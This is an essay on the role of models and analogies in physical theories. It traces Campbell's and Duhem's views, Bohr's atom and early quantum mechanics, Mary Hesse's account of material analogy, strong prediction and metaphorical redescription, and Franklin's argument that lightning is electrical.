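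Campbell traced the fault to the theory's lack of an analogy. The letters c and d behave like nothing in particular, whereas the points in the gas theory obey the laws of a swarm of small elastic bodies. Abrantes (2004), in *Models and the Dynamics of Theories*, quotes his conclusion that analogies are "an utterly essential part of theories", not aids that physicists can remove once the theory is established. Campbell reasoned that a theory's meaning includes the ideas it brings to mind as well as the laws it implies. He therefore thought that even a false theory could be valuable, while a false law is worthless.

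### Familiarity or growth

Campbell gave two accounts of what the analogy is for. In *The Explanation of Laws*, a chapter of his popular book *What Is Science?* (1921), he put familiarity first. Few people have measured the pressure of a gas, but everyone knows roughly what happens when solid bodies collide, so tracing the pressure to collisions makes the gas intelligible. He compared this to translating a sentence from an unknown language into a known one. He denied that science explains a law by deriving it from a more general one, since someone who asks why hydrogen expands when heated, and is told that all gases do, will naturally ask why all gases do.

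His other account concerned how theories grow. Boyle's law follows from the gas theory even if molecules are points. But small bodies normally have some size, so it was natural to give the molecules one. The theory then has a new consequence: a gas so compressed that its molecules fill much of the space should resist further compression more than Boyle's law allows. Daniel Bernoulli had worked out a correction of this kind in 1738, long before anyone could compress a gas enough to check it. At 0 °C and about a thousand atmospheres, nitrogen takes up roughly twice the volume that Boyle's law predicts.

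Abrantes holds that Campbell was mainly concerned with this second account, not with visualisation or understanding. That reading fits the 1920 book better than the 1921 chapter, where Campbell calls the explanation of laws an end in itself and says he cannot see why anyone would be interested in a science that stopped at discovering them. The second account is also the stronger one, because historians can check the growth of a theory, whereas familiarity depends on the audience. Campbell himself noticed that everyday scientific explanations often use ideas less familiar than the facts they explain. For example, many more people know that pipes burst in a frost than know that water expands when it freezes.

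### What is wrong with the artificial theory

Duhem could have rejected Campbell's artificial theory without mentioning analogy. It uses a hypothesis and two dictionary entries to express one short law, so it saves no effort. It connects that law to no other, so it classifies nothing. It also has no empirical content beyond the problem that prompted it. In the philosopher Imre Lakatos's later scheme, as Hendry (1995) sets it out in *Realism, History and the Quantum Theory*, this makes a theory ad hoc in the most basic way.

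Because the example lacks an analogy, economy and new predictions, we can't tell from its failure which of these matters. One way to separate them is to repair one fault and leave the others. Suppose someone adds a third dictionary entry, under which c⁴d⁴ times a constant is the heat that a blackened piece of the metal radiates each second. Since cd is bT, c⁴d⁴ is b⁴T⁴, and the theory now implies that the radiated heat is proportional to T⁴, a true law that Josef Stefan had proposed in 1879. The theory also implies that radiated heat rises as the fourth power of resistance, so it now covers two laws and links them. It still seems worthless, because someone who already knew Stefan's law chose the new entry to fit it. Nothing about c and d gives anyone a reason to try c⁴d⁴ before c³d³. In the gas theory, thinking about small bodies suggested the next thing to try, which was giving the molecules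 a size.

That partly supports Campbell. The repaired theory lacks guidance about how to extend it, but a picture is only one possible source of guidance. Thermodynamics had others. In 1849 James Thomson, William's brother, deduced from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines that pressure should lower the freezing point of water, by about 0.0075 °C for each extra atmosphere. William tested this the next year and found close agreement. James's deduction used no hidden mechanism. Campbell could have replied that Carnot had compared heat passing from a hot body to a cold one with water falling through a mill. But physicists soon gave up the idea of heat as a fluid and kept Carnot's result in a corrected form, so in this case the analogy was a temporary aid.

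A theory can also have a good analogy but a wrong law. In the early 1900s Paul Drude and Hendrik Lorentz treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of small particles that carry both electricity and heat. This picture made it clear why good conductors of electricity are also good conductors of heat. But in Lorentz's version, resistance should rise only with the square root of the absolute temperature if the number of electrons and the distance between collisions stay the same. Campbell's absurd theory correctly describes how resistance varies with temperature and the electron gas does not, yet physicists reasonably kept working on the electron gas because, in the terms used earlier, it deserved pursuit before it deserved acceptance. It is a good example of Campbell's claim that moving particles would offer some explanation of gases even if no one could deduce the gas laws correctly from them,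 "though the explanation would not be true".

The logical empiricists wanted to restate theories in a precise logical form. One of them, Carl Hempel, objected that Campbell never showed that analogy is logically essential to explanation. Abrantes replies that Hempel reduced Campbell's analogies to equations of the same form, and so left out the ideas the analogies bring to mind. Abrantes is right, but Hempel could agree and still ask why those ideas belong to the theory and not to the psychology of the people who use it. Rudolf Carnap, another logical empiricist, placed such ideas outside the theory. According to Frigg, he thought models were at best useful for teaching or discovery, or pleasing to look at.

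Campbell also weakened his claim by stretching the word "analogy". He counted Fourier's theory of heat conduction as a proper theory, although it has no hidden particles and all its ideas correspond to measurable quantities. He said the analogy in this case is between the hypothesis and the laws it explains. Duhem did not object to analogies of that sort. Mary Hesse later wrote a dialogue between a Campbellian and a Duhemist, in which the Campbellian defends the narrower claim that theories need models with familiar content.

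### Bohr's atom

Niels Bohr's atom of 1913 is a hard case for both sides, because the picture in it was vivid, productive and wrong. Ernest Rutherford had concluded two years earlier that an atom has a small heavy nucleus, with electrons somewhere around it. By the ordinary laws of electricity, an electron in orbit should give off light, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. Bohr simply assumed otherwise:

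- An electron can occupy only certain orbits, called stationary states, and gives off no light while it stays in one. Ordinary mechanics describes its motion there.
- When it passes from an orbit of energy E₁ to one of lower energy E₂, it emits light of a single frequency ν, with hν = E₁ − E₂. Here h is Planck's constant, which Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to explain the radiation of hot bodies.
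- In the permitted circular orbits, the electron's mass times its speed times the radius of the orbit is a whole number n times h/2π.

The energies then follow in a few lines. Let the nucleus have a charge of Z units, each of size e, and let the electron have mass m, speed v and distance r from the nucleus. The electric attraction holds the electron in its circle, so, in the units Bohr used, mv²/r = Ze²/r². With mvr = nh/2π, this gives

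v = 2πZe²/nh.

The total energy of the orbit is −mv²/2, or

E = −2π²mZ²e⁴/(n²h²),

and for hydrogen, where Z is 1, a jump from orbit n₁ to orbit n₂ produces light of frequency

ν = (2π²me⁴/h³)(1/n₂² − 1/n₁²).

Spectroscopists had known a formula of this shape since the 1880s, when Johann Balmer found it by fitting the visible lines of hydrogen, but no one knew where its constant came from. The measured value was 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr put in the best available values of e, m and h and got 3.1 × 10¹⁵, about 6 per cent too low. He could not expect a closer match, because he calculated m from e and the known ratio of charge to mass. The result therefore depended on the fifth power of e, and an error of 1 per cent in e would shift it by 5 per cent. Bohr had chosen his assumptions with Balmer's formula in view, so his theory accommodates the formula's shape, but he had no free number to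 adjust to match the size of the constant.

Helium provided a better test. Edward Pickering had found an unusual series of lines in the light of a star, and in 1912 Alfred Fowler produced such lines in the laboratory from a mixture of hydrogen and helium. Both men attributed them to hydrogen, but Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. With one electron left and Z = 2, such an atom should have a constant four times that of hydrogen. Fowler objected that the lines did not quite fit, because they required a ratio of about 4.0016.

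Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. A nucleus of finite mass M must move too, as the Sun does slightly under the pull of its planets, and the correct calculation replaces m with m/(1 + m/M). A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1836) ÷ (1 + 1/7294) = 4.0016.

Fowler accepted the result, and the helium evidence impressed Albert Einstein, among others. The agreement to five figures is much more impressive than the calculated value of the constant itself, because the uncertain values of e and h cancel out. Campbell could have cited it as a clear example of his view, since the correction came directly from picturing the atom as a solar system. A follower of Duhem could answer that the correction came from the mechanics of any two bodies that attract each other.

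The solar system was already a poor guide to other parts of the theory. A planet can orbit at any distance, whereas Bohr allowed the electron only certain orbits. An ordinary charge in orbit also emits light at the frequency of its revolution. If K is the constant in front of Bohr's bracket, the electron in hydrogen circles 2K times a second in the first orbit and K/4 times a second in the second, but a jump from the second to the first gives light of frequency 3K/4, which matches neither. The frequencies converge only for very large orbits. Rutherford asked Bohr how the frequency of the light could be fixed before the electron had reached its new orbit, and the picture could not explain this.

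Hendry argues that Bohr nevertheless relied on a physical interpretation, not only on equations. Bohr reinterpreted his equations without altering them and could then explain new sets of facts, so something other than the equations must have changed. This is evidence against the view that a theory is only its mathematics. But it doesn't show that the interpretation had to be a picture, because no one could visualise the jump, the assumption that made the most difference.

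### The failure on neutral helium

Bohr's orbits failed for the ordinary helium atom, which has two electrons. He first placed both electrons on one circle of radius r, at opposite ends of a diameter. The nucleus attracts each electron with a force of 2e²/r². The other electron, at a distance of 2r, repels it with a quarter of e²/r², so each electron moves as if the nucleus had a charge of 1.75e. Removing hydrogen's electron takes 13.6 electronvolts, a unit of energy, so removing both of helium's should take 2 × 1.75² × 13.6, or 83.3. Once one electron is gone, removing the other takes 4 × 13.6, or 54.4. Removing the first should therefore take the difference, 28.9 electronvolts, but the measured figure is 24.6.

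Physicists tried other arrangements of the orbits. In the early 1920s Hendrik Kramers and John Van Vleck calculated the energy for two orbits tilted against each other and got about 20.7, which is too low by nearly as much as Bohr's figure was too high. Max Born and Werner Heisenberg studied helium atoms with one electron far from the nucleus, where the calculations are more reliable, but could not reproduce the measured energies. After these failures, physicists could no longer blame the disagreement on a poor choice of orbit.

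### Heisenberg and Schrödinger

In July 1925 Heisenberg proposed to stop calculating orbits. No one had observed the position of an electron in an atom, or the time it takes to complete an orbit. Spectroscopists observe the frequency and brightness of the light, and he built a mechanics that related only such quantities. Each quantity belongs to a pair of states, so he arranged them in square tables, which Born recognised as matrices. Early in 1926 Wolfgang Pauli derived the energies of hydrogen from this theory without using orbits.

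Heisenberg dropped the picture but kept an analogy with classical mechanics. He retained the form of the classical equations of motion, changed what their symbols stand for, and required the results to approach the classical ones for large quantum numbers. Duhem had recommended this kind of analogy.

Erwin Schrödinger got the same hydrogen energies within weeks, by a different method. Light travels in straight rays as long as obstacles are much larger than its wavelength, but otherwise its wave behavior becomes visible. Schrödinger supposed that ordinary mechanics is likewise an approximation, which breaks down inside an atom. He wrote an equation for a wave around the nucleus. It has acceptable solutions only at certain energies, as a string fixed at both ends vibrates only at certain pitches. He hoped that an atom would turn out to be a vibrating cloud of electric charge, with no jumps.

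Schrödinger and Heisenberg disliked each other's theories. Schrödinger wrote in 1926 that the lack of *Anschaulichkeit*, roughly visualisability, in Heisenberg's theory had discouraged, if not repelled, him. He thought that people can't understand what they can't grasp in space and time, and he refused to believe that atoms couldn't be understood in this way. Heisenberg wrote to Pauli that the more he considered the physical side of Schrödinger's theory, the more repulsive he found it, and that the claims about visualisability were rubbish.

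Schrödinger showed that spring that the two theories give the same results. If a theory were only its consequences, this should have ended the dispute, but the men kept arguing. Hendry takes this as evidence that each had a physical interpretation in mind all along, which had led him to his mathematics and which the proof did not affect.

Schrödinger's hope of picturing electrons as waves ran into a mathematical problem. For one electron, the wave has a value at each point of ordinary space, so it is easy to imagine as a cloud. For two electrons it has a value for each pair of positions, so it needs six coordinates, and for ten electrons it needs thirty. Hendrik Lorentz pointed this out to Schrödinger in 1926. He also objected that a compact bundle of waves inside an atom would soon spread out, while electrons are always detected whole. In the same year, Born proposed that the square of the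 wave's size gives the probability of finding the electrons in given places, and most physicists adopted his reading.

In 1927 Heisenberg reclaimed the disputed word *anschaulich* for quantum mechanics in the title of his paper on the uncertainty principle. He now said that a theory is *anschaulich* when we can think through its experimental consequences in simple cases without contradiction, even if we have no mental image of it. The principle limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be fixed. In its modern form, the product of the two uncertainties is at least h/4π. Locating the electron in hydrogen to within a tenth of the radius of Bohr's smallest orbit makes its speed uncertain by at least 11,000 kilometres per second, five times the speed Bohr had given it. Such an electron has no path to picture, although the philosopher Alisa Bokulich has since argued that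 fictional orbits can still explain some features of atoms.

Textbooks continued to show the orbits. According to Frigg, Ernest Nagel observed in 1961 that authors usually present Bohr's theory in terms readers can visualise, because a formal exposition would be longer and harder to follow. But the drawings did not help physicists calculate the energy needed to remove one electron from a helium atom. In 1929 Egil Hylleraas calculated it using Schrödinger's equation, with its wave in six dimensions, and came within about a hundredth of an electronvolt of the measured value.

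## Hesse's case that pictures make prediction and explanation possible, 1953–1966

Quantum mechanics seemed to vindicate Duhem, since physicists could calculate the energy of the helium atom without being able to picture the atom. Mary Hesse accepted part of his view. In *Models in Physics*, Hesse (1953) defended the view that scientific theories are hypothetico-deductive, meaning that a scientist proposes a hypothesis, deduces consequences from it and compares them with observation. The hypothesis need not describe a mechanism. Using examples from nineteenth-century mathematical physics, she argued that equations without a mechanical interpretation can serve the same purpose as earlier mechanical models.

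James MacCullagh's theory of light shows how this can happen. In 1839 MacCullagh, a mathematician in Dublin, wrote a formula for the energy of the ether that depended only on how far its parts had rotated. From this he derived the known laws for how crystals reflect and bend light. No known solid behaved this way, so the formula had no believable mechanism behind it. But around 1880 George FitzGerald noticed that the energy in Maxwell's electromagnetic theory had the same mathematical form. This let him use MacCullagh's mathematics to work out what an electromagnetic wave should do when it meets a surface.

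Hesse also pointed out in 1953 that most physicists regard a model as analogous to nature, not as a literal description of it. Duhem could have agreed with much of this. But nothing in MacCullagh's formula referred to magnets, and FitzGerald could make the connection only because he already had Maxwell's theory, whose symbols physicists had linked to charges, currents and magnets. Hesse's book *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963, revised in 1966) is largely about this further step, from a symbol in an equation to something new that people can observe.

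### The dialogue

The book opens with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, a follower of Campbell and a follower of Duhem. The Duhemist holds the usual view at the time, that models help some people think of theories but a theory doesn't need one once it exists. His example is August Kekulé, who said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, but chemistry textbooks leave out the snake.

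The Campbellian answers that models are essential to the logic of theories, not just to their discovery. To say what he means, he sorts the features of billiard balls into the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The Duhemist finds this useful but spots an ambiguity. "The model" of a gas could mean actual billiard balls, colour and shine included. It could also mean what a physicist has in mind when she thinks about molecules: small bodies that have some of the properties of billiard balls and lack others. Hesse gives the two senses separate names:

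- Model₁ is the source without the known negative analogy. It has only those features that the target shares or may turn out to share.
- Model₂ is the whole source, including the known negative analogy.

The Campbellian's claim is about model₁. Nobody ever proposed model₂ as a description of a gas, so the fact that molecules aren't red is no objection. The contents of model₁ also change as people learn more. In 1860 Maxwell's model₁ of a gas included hard surfaces. After he measured the viscosity of air at two temperatures, hardness became part of the negative analogy and remained only in model₂.

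The Duhemist now proposes to remove the neutral analogy as well. That leaves only the known positive analogy, which a physicist can state in equations without mentioning balls. The Campbellian replies that this would suit only a theory that had stopped growing. While physicists are still working with a model, they don't know how far the likeness extends, and much of their research consists in finding out. Frigg's example is the Moon's core. For a long time no one knew whether it was like the Earth's, and research has only recently moved this feature from the neutral to the positive analogy. Hesse explains, in a remark reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, that scientists look to the source because they understand it better than they understand the target.

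With this reply, the Campbellian more or less concedes that a finished theory can do without a model, which is a good part of what Duhem wanted. He still has to show that without a model a physicist has no reason to extend a theory in one direction rather than another.

### From pitch to colour

His main example is the comparison between sound and light. At a fixed point, a simple wave makes some quantity y rise and fall with time t as

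y = a sin 2πft,

where a is the size of the swing and f, the frequency, is the number of swings per second. In the theory of sound both letters correspond to something people can hear. A larger a makes a louder sound, and a higher f makes a higher note.

Suppose a physicist uses the same equation for light. It helps her explain how light reflects from a mirror and spreads out after a narrow slit. She has matched a with brightness, but she hasn't yet matched f with anything she can see. The mathematics alone gives her no reason to choose colour, because the equation stays the same whether f corresponds to colour, to some other property or to nothing observable.

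The likeness between light and sound gives her a reason. People could compare colours with notes before they had a wave theory of either. Equally loud notes can differ in pitch, just as equally bright lights can differ in colour. Since frequency determines pitch, she can reasonably expect it to determine colour. Frigg distinguishes cases in which source and target share a property from cases in which their properties are merely similar, and pitch and colour are merely similar. The similarity also has limits. A listener can pick out the separate notes in a chord, but a mixture of red and green light looks yellow.

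An experiment with two slits shows the difference between what Hesse calls weak and strong prediction. Light of a single colour passes through two narrow slits 0.5 millimetres apart and makes a row of bright bands on a screen 1 metre away. The distance s from one bright band to the next is

s = cL/fd,

where c is the speed of light, L is the distance to the screen and d is the distance between the slits. If the bands are 1.3 millimetres apart, the physicist can predict that moving the screen back to 2 metres will put them 2.6 millimetres apart. This is a weak prediction, a new value of a quantity that the theory already covered.

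A strong prediction brings in an observable property that the theory did not previously cover. If f corresponds to colour, changing the colour of the light should change the distance between the bands, and the physicist can predict this before trying a second colour. She would be right, since with the screen back at 1 metre, changing from red to blue light reduces the distance from 1.3 millimetres to about 0.9 millimetres.

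The analogy does not settle which way the distance will change, because nothing about high and low notes indicates whether red or blue light has the higher frequency. She needs a measurement for that. Once she has it, she can predict other effects of colour, such as the coloured rings that appear where two curved pieces of glass nearly touch. In 1801 Thomas Young, who had worked on sound before he turned to light, used Newton's measurements of those rings to calculate a wavelength of 0.0000266 inches for the extreme red and 0.0000167 inches for the extreme violet. These are about 676 and 424 nanometres, near the ends of the range that people can see.

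By Hesse's definition, Maxwell's result about viscosity was also a strong prediction. The kinetic theory had covered pressure, volume and temperature, and no term in pV = (1/3)Nmv² stands for friction. The picture of wandering balls gave Maxwell his reason to connect the theory with friction. The bright spot that Poisson deduced from Fresnel's theory was a weak prediction, because the theory already covered the brightness of light at different places. The spot astonished people, but Hesse classifies predictions as weak or strong by what they are about, not by how surprising they are.

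### The Duhemist's replies

The Duhemist answers that the physicist needs no reason to match f with colour, because she can guess and then test the guess. Karl Popper similarly held that, in science generally, it does not matter where scientists get their conjectures as long as they try hard to refute them. For light, trying every match might not have taken long. If she had two letters to match with four observable properties, say brightness, colour, direction and polarisation, there would be only 12 ways to do it.

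But scientists regard some predictions as reasonable before testing them, and they spend money and sometimes risk lives on them. If the physicist were only guessing, she would have no more reason to expect f to be colour than anything else on the list. The list of four is also too short, since f might correspond to a combination of properties or to one nobody had thought of measuring. The Duhemist has shown that people could have discovered the connection between frequency and colour without thinking about sound, but not that they would have had any reason to expect it, which is what the dispute is about.

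He then says that a scientist should choose the simplest extension of the theory. This works for choosing between different formulas that fit the same observations, such as a straight line and a wavy curve through the same points. But here the formula is the same whatever f corresponds to, so its simplicity is no reason to choose colour.

A Duhemist could still argue that the theory has a letter without a use and light has a property without an explanation, so matching them is tidier than introducing another letter. But colour was not the only unexplained property. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens found that when a crystal of Iceland spar splits a ray of light in two, the two rays behave differently in a second crystal. This effect, which physicists later called polarisation, depends on the direction in which the wave vibrates. Tidiness alone would not have shown whether f should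 explain colour or polarisation. The analogy with sound, however, misled Young about polarisation. Sound in air vibrates along the direction in which it travels, and Young at first assumed that light does too, which left him unable to explain the effect.

The Duhemist argues more successfully from mathematics. Modern physicists often extend an equation by mathematical reasoning when they have no picture, and Hesse's 1953 paper supports this argument. The Campbellian replies that physicists still use pictures in quantum theory, where they think of an electron as a particle for some purposes and as a wave for others. Each picture has a large negative analogy, but each also has features that physicists don't yet know whether electrons share, and these can still guide research.

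Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron is a good test of this exchange. In 1928 Dirac found an equation for the electron that agreed with relativity, but it had unwanted solutions with negative energy. Two years later he suggested that electrons already fill nearly all of these negative-energy states, and that an empty one would behave like a positively charged particle. He was thinking of the gap that an electron leaves when X-rays knock it out of the inner part of an atom. He first took the empty states for protons, but in 1931 he proposed a new particle with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found it in cosmic rays the following year.

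The extra solutions came from the mathematics, and Dirac used the picture of gaps to connect them with something an experimenter could find. That favours the Campbellian. But the theory already covered mass and charge, so by Hesse's definition the positron was only a weak prediction. The example is therefore consistent with her claim that strong predictions need a model. It also makes that claim less important, because it shows how much physicists can achieve with weak predictions.

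Even if a model gives the physicist a reason to match f with colour, the Duhemist can raise a deeper objection by asking why it is a good reason. If the likeness between pitch and colour doesn't make a further likeness more probable, the physicist is still guessing. Hesse recognised this, and later chapters of her book set conditions on analogical arguments and try to justify them. Bartha judges that she had only limited success with the justification.

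### Explanation as redescription

For the 1966 edition Hesse added an essay, *The Explanatory Function of Metaphor*, in which she turned from prediction to explanation. Philosophers at the time usually followed Carl Hempel, who held that scientists explain something by deducing it from general laws together with statements about the particular circumstances. Hesse started from the conditions that this account sets:

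- Scientists can deduce the thing they want to explain from the explanation.
- The explanation contains at least one general law that the deduction needs.
- No observation has so far shown the explanation to be false.
- The explanation yields predictions.

Hesse thought it was too strict to require that what is explained follow deductively from the theory that explains it. As Paul Feyerabend and others had pointed out, accepted explanations often fail to meet this condition. For example, Newton's theory of gravitation is commonly said to explain Galileo's law that a falling body gains speed at a constant rate, but the law does not follow from the theory. Gravity weakens with height, so a stone's acceleration 100 metres above the ground is about 3 parts in 100,000 smaller than at ground level. Newton's theory instead implies a corrected law that is very close to Galileo's.

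Hesse therefore asked only for an approximate fit between an explanation and what it explains. Logic alone can't determine how close the fit has to be. Scientists have to judge this by how well the explanation agrees with the other theories they accept, and by whether the corrected law describes the facts better than the old one.

Strict deduction also has a problem with vocabulary. According to the deductive account, scientists describe what they want to explain in observational terms, such as "echo", and explain it in theoretical terms, such as "pressure wave". To connect the two, they need extra rules like the entries in Campbell's dictionary, and Bartha notes that Hesse considered these rules problematic. She held instead that there is only one language, the one people use to describe what they observe, and that they keep extending it by metaphor. For example, physicists took the word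 "wave" from water and applied it to sound, along with much of what people knew about water.

Hesse based her account of metaphor on the work of the philosopher Max Black, who rejected the older view that a metaphor is a short comparison that a list of similarities could always replace. Black argued that someone who calls a man a wolf leads others to notice certain things about him and overlook the rest, guided by what they believe about wolves. Wolves may also seem a little more human afterwards. Hesse thought the same thing happens in science. When people described nature as a machine, they also came to see machines differently, as pieces of matter in motion.

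On this view, to explain something is to redescribe it in the vocabulary of the source. Suppose someone claps 170 metres from a cliff and hears the clap again one second later. A physicist redescribes the clap as a pressure wave that travels at 340 metres per second and bounces off the cliff. The wave travels 340 metres in total, so we should expect a delay of one second.

But the physicist can now use the rest of the vocabulary of waves too. Waves on a pond cancel out where the crest of one meets the trough of another, so it is natural to ask whether two sounds can produce silence, a strange question for someone who thinks of sounds only as noises. If two loudspeakers play the same note at 340 swings per second, the waves are 1 metre long. The sound should then be faintest where one loudspeaker is half a metre further away than the other, and experiments confirm this. An explanation of the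 delay of echoes has led to a prediction about loudness, which is a strong prediction.

Unlike poets, who may mix images that clash, scientists expect the parts of a metaphor to be consistent and try to work it out in numerical detail. They can also discover that a metaphor is wrong, and Hesse gave the examples of heat as a fluid and the classical wave theory of light. She thought that not just any metaphor could work, because scientists take up a model only if they already see some likeness between it and what they want to explain.

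Hempel held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and differ mainly in whether people already know the fact when they deduce it. Hesse thought the relation was less symmetrical. She required an explanation to yield predictions, and especially wanted strong ones, but she didn't consider this sufficient. A sailor with a long record of tides can predict tomorrow's high water fairly well, but he hasn't explained it, because he hasn't redescribed the tides as anything else.

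A scientist can claim to have explained something before her new predictions come true, provided that her redescription approximately fits the known facts and gives her reasonable grounds for expecting new ones. Observation must also not have shown the explanation to be false, so if the new predictions fail, she has to correct it or give it up. Hesse thus traced explanatory and predictive success to the same act of redescription, which makes sense of known facts and supplies words for facts that no one has looked for yet. Hesse relaxed the demand for deduction but kept the demand for prediction, because without it people could claim to explain anything by describing it in impressive new words. In *Explanation as metaphorical redescription*, Bradie (1998) developed this account further, drawing on Black and Thomas Kuhn as well as Hesse.

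Hesse's argument about prediction is hard to reconcile with her account of metaphor. Bartha points out that an analogical argument depends on words keeping their meanings, but metaphors change them. For example, when physicists first called light a wave, the word implied a substance, the ether, for the wave to travel through, which it no longer does. A physicist in 1850 could not have known that the inference to a substance would fail while the inference from pitch to colour would hold. According to Bartha, Hesse treated the two problems largely separately in 1966. By 1974 she saw a serious tension between them, and she grew more pessimistic about finding a logic for analogical arguments.

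### Critics and later readers

Achinstein (1964), in *Models, Analogies, and Theories*, attacked the view that a model of a theory is simply another theory with the same mathematics. He argued that physical similarities matter more than this view allows, because they help scientists understand a theory's concepts and develop its assumptions. Sharing an equation does not always make one theory a model of another. Frigg reports a similar objection from Marshall Spector, who pointed out that the theories of sound and of electric circuits share a formal structure despite their different subject matter.

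Frigg adds that the logical empiricists would not have been impressed, because they did not think it was their job to describe what scientists call a model. Hesse's argument is harder for them to dismiss, because it depends on whether a formal theory contains any reason to extend it to new observable properties, and they did consider that sort of question their job. The argument does not depend on how physicists use the word "model."

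Hesse could welcome most of this, but Achinstein also insisted on separating models from analogies, and that distinction raises a problem for her argument. Bohr's model of the atom is a set of assumptions about atoms, while the solar system is a separate system that atoms resemble in a few ways. Hesse calls both "models" and distinguishes them by a subscript. This makes it easy to confuse the claim that physicists need assumptions about the hidden system with the claim that they need a familiar source for those assumptions. Only the second claim separates the Campbellian from the Duhemist, since hardly anyone denies the first.

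D. H. Mellor's article *Models and Analogies in Science: Duhem versus Campbell?* (1968) questioned whether Duhem and Campbell were as opposed as Hesse's dialogue suggests. He had good reason to doubt it, since Duhem admired analogies between mathematical theories and Campbell found an analogy even in Fourier's theory of heat. But this is mainly an objection to the names of Hesse's speakers. Her argument about pitch and colour is just as strong if neither man held the view she assigned to his follower.

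Her definition of material analogy has attracted more criticism. She described such analogies in one place as resting on common properties and in another as "pre-theoretic analogies between observables". Frigg considers the first description too broad, because two systems can also share a mathematical structure, and the second too narrow, because material properties need not be observable. He suggests deciding case by case. Nappo (2025), in *Hesse on materiality and induction*, replies to the related complaint that her requirements for a strong analogical argument are too restrictive. He thinks readers have commonly misunderstood her distinction between formal and material analogy, and he interprets and partly refines her view.

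Nappo's chapter appears in a volume that Pietro Gori edited for the centenary of Hesse's birth. Gori's institute in Lisbon, IFILNOVA, emphasises her interest in the metaphorical side of scientific language in its announcement, *Mary B. Hesse (1924–2016)* (2025). In another chapter, *Wittgenstein and Hesse on Models and Metaphors*, Hommen (2025) pairs her with Ludwig Wittgenstein, from whom she took the idea that things with the same name may be linked by overlapping similarities without all sharing a single feature. In a talk in Paderborn in January 2026, Gori attributed to her a moderate constructivism and a view of models and metaphors as symbolic systems for depicting the world, according to the notice *Talk on Mary Hesse and &HPS*. This makes her later work sound rather distant from the question of whether f is colour.

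Hesse called analogical reasoning inductive, but Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, thinks "abductive" is a better word. Abductive reasoning goes from some facts to a hypothesis that would account for them. If she is right, the likeness between pitch and colour may give the physicist a good reason to pursue the idea that f is colour without making it probable enough to accept. That is a weaker conclusion than the Campbellian wanted, but it still answers the Duhemist's claim that any guess is as good as another.

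Nersessian also doubts that scientists usually find a suitable source ready-made. In one type of psychological experiment, people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army to avoid the mines on the roads. They then have to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to divide the rays in the same way, but people have trouble thinking of the story without a hint. Scientists at work draw on sources they know well, and seem to find analogies more easily. But in the advanced research that Nersessian studied, there was often no solved problem to copy, so the scientists had to build a source from what they knew of the target and of more familiar things.

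Maxwell's vortices, with their idle wheels, were a source built to fit its target. A scientist who builds such a source should expect it to agree with the target on the points she had in mind, so this agreement gives her little reason to expect further agreement. She learns more from consequences she did not build in, such as the speed of the waves in Maxwell's cells.

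## When an analogy gives support before any test, 1966 to the present

Hesse still had to say when a likeness between two systems is a reason to expect a further likeness. Often it isn't. The Moon's dark patches look like seas but contain no water, and whales look like fish but have no gills. Her three conditions for trusting an analogy before anyone has tested its conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, are these:

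- Material analogy: source and target share some observable features.
- Causal connection: in the source, the shared features have a causal connection with the feature that the scientist wants to carry over, and nothing known rules out the same kind of connection in the target.
- No essential difference: no one has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source. Hesse did not define "essential", but suggested that it covers whatever has close causal ties to the known similarities.

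### Franklin's pointed rods

Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning is a good test case because he wrote it down before anyone had done the experiment. In *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to John Mitchel dated April 29, 1749*, he had already used "electrical fire", his name for electricity, to explain thunderstorms. He thought a body keeps its electrical fire until a body with less comes near, and that the fire then passes across with a snap.

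Later that year Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles laboratory electricity. Both give light of the same colour, move swiftly and in crooked lines, pass through metals, make a crack, and can exist in water or ice. Both also tear bodies apart, kill animals, melt metals, ignite flammable materials, and smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracts electricity in the laboratory, but Franklin did not know whether it also attracts lightning. Since the two agreed wherever he could compare them, he thought it probable that they agreed in this too, and he called for an experiment to test it.

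Franklin's argument easily meets the condition of material analogy, because anyone could see, hear or smell most of the twelve similarities without a theory of electricity. He had found in the laboratory that the twelve features occur together with the attraction to points, but he knew of no causal connection between them. The argument therefore fails Hesse's causal condition if the condition is read strictly, even though the argument seems reasonable.

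However, she asked only for causal relations "in some acceptable scientific sense". Norton observes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the accounts of causation she listed range from regular co-occurrence to causes that produce or necessitate their effects. Franklin's argument meets this requirement only if co-occurrence is enough. He also suspected that a single fluid produced all thirteen effects, which would give them a common cause, but that was part of what he wanted to find out.

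The argument also meets the condition of no essential difference, given what people knew in 1749. A laboratory spark jumps a few centimetres and a lightning stroke can be kilometres long, but no one had shown that points lose their effect at that scale. In May 1752 an assistant of Thomas-François Dalibard drew sparks from a tall pointed iron rod near Paris as a storm passed over, which showed that storm clouds carry electricity. Franklin's narrower conclusion about points has less support. In trials on a mountain in New Mexico in the 1990s, lightning struck twelve blunt rods and none of the sharp ones.

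### Heat as a fluid

Physicists relied on an analogy with fluids when they developed the theory of heat conduction. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, much as a fluid flows from high pressure to low. The analogy had observable similarities and a clear causal connection, since a difference in temperature drives heat as a difference in pressure drives a fluid. Fluid does not appear or vanish as it flows, so physicists expected the same of heat.

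James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that heat is not conserved. He let falling weights turn a paddle in water, and the water became warmer although no heat had flowed into it from anything hotter. A weight of 10 kilograms that falls 2 metres can warm 100 grams of water by nearly half a degree Celsius. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so Hesse held that the analogy between heat and a fluid became unacceptable once physicists knew that heat is not conserved.

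Before Joule, however, the analogy met all three conditions. So did the argument that light, being a wave, needs a medium to travel in. Norton uses both cases to show that a general warning against weak analogies would have done little to help an early nineteenth-century physicist, because these analogies looked strong at the time. Hesse's condition depends on what people have already shown, so an analogy can meet it and still fail because of a difference nobody has discovered yet.

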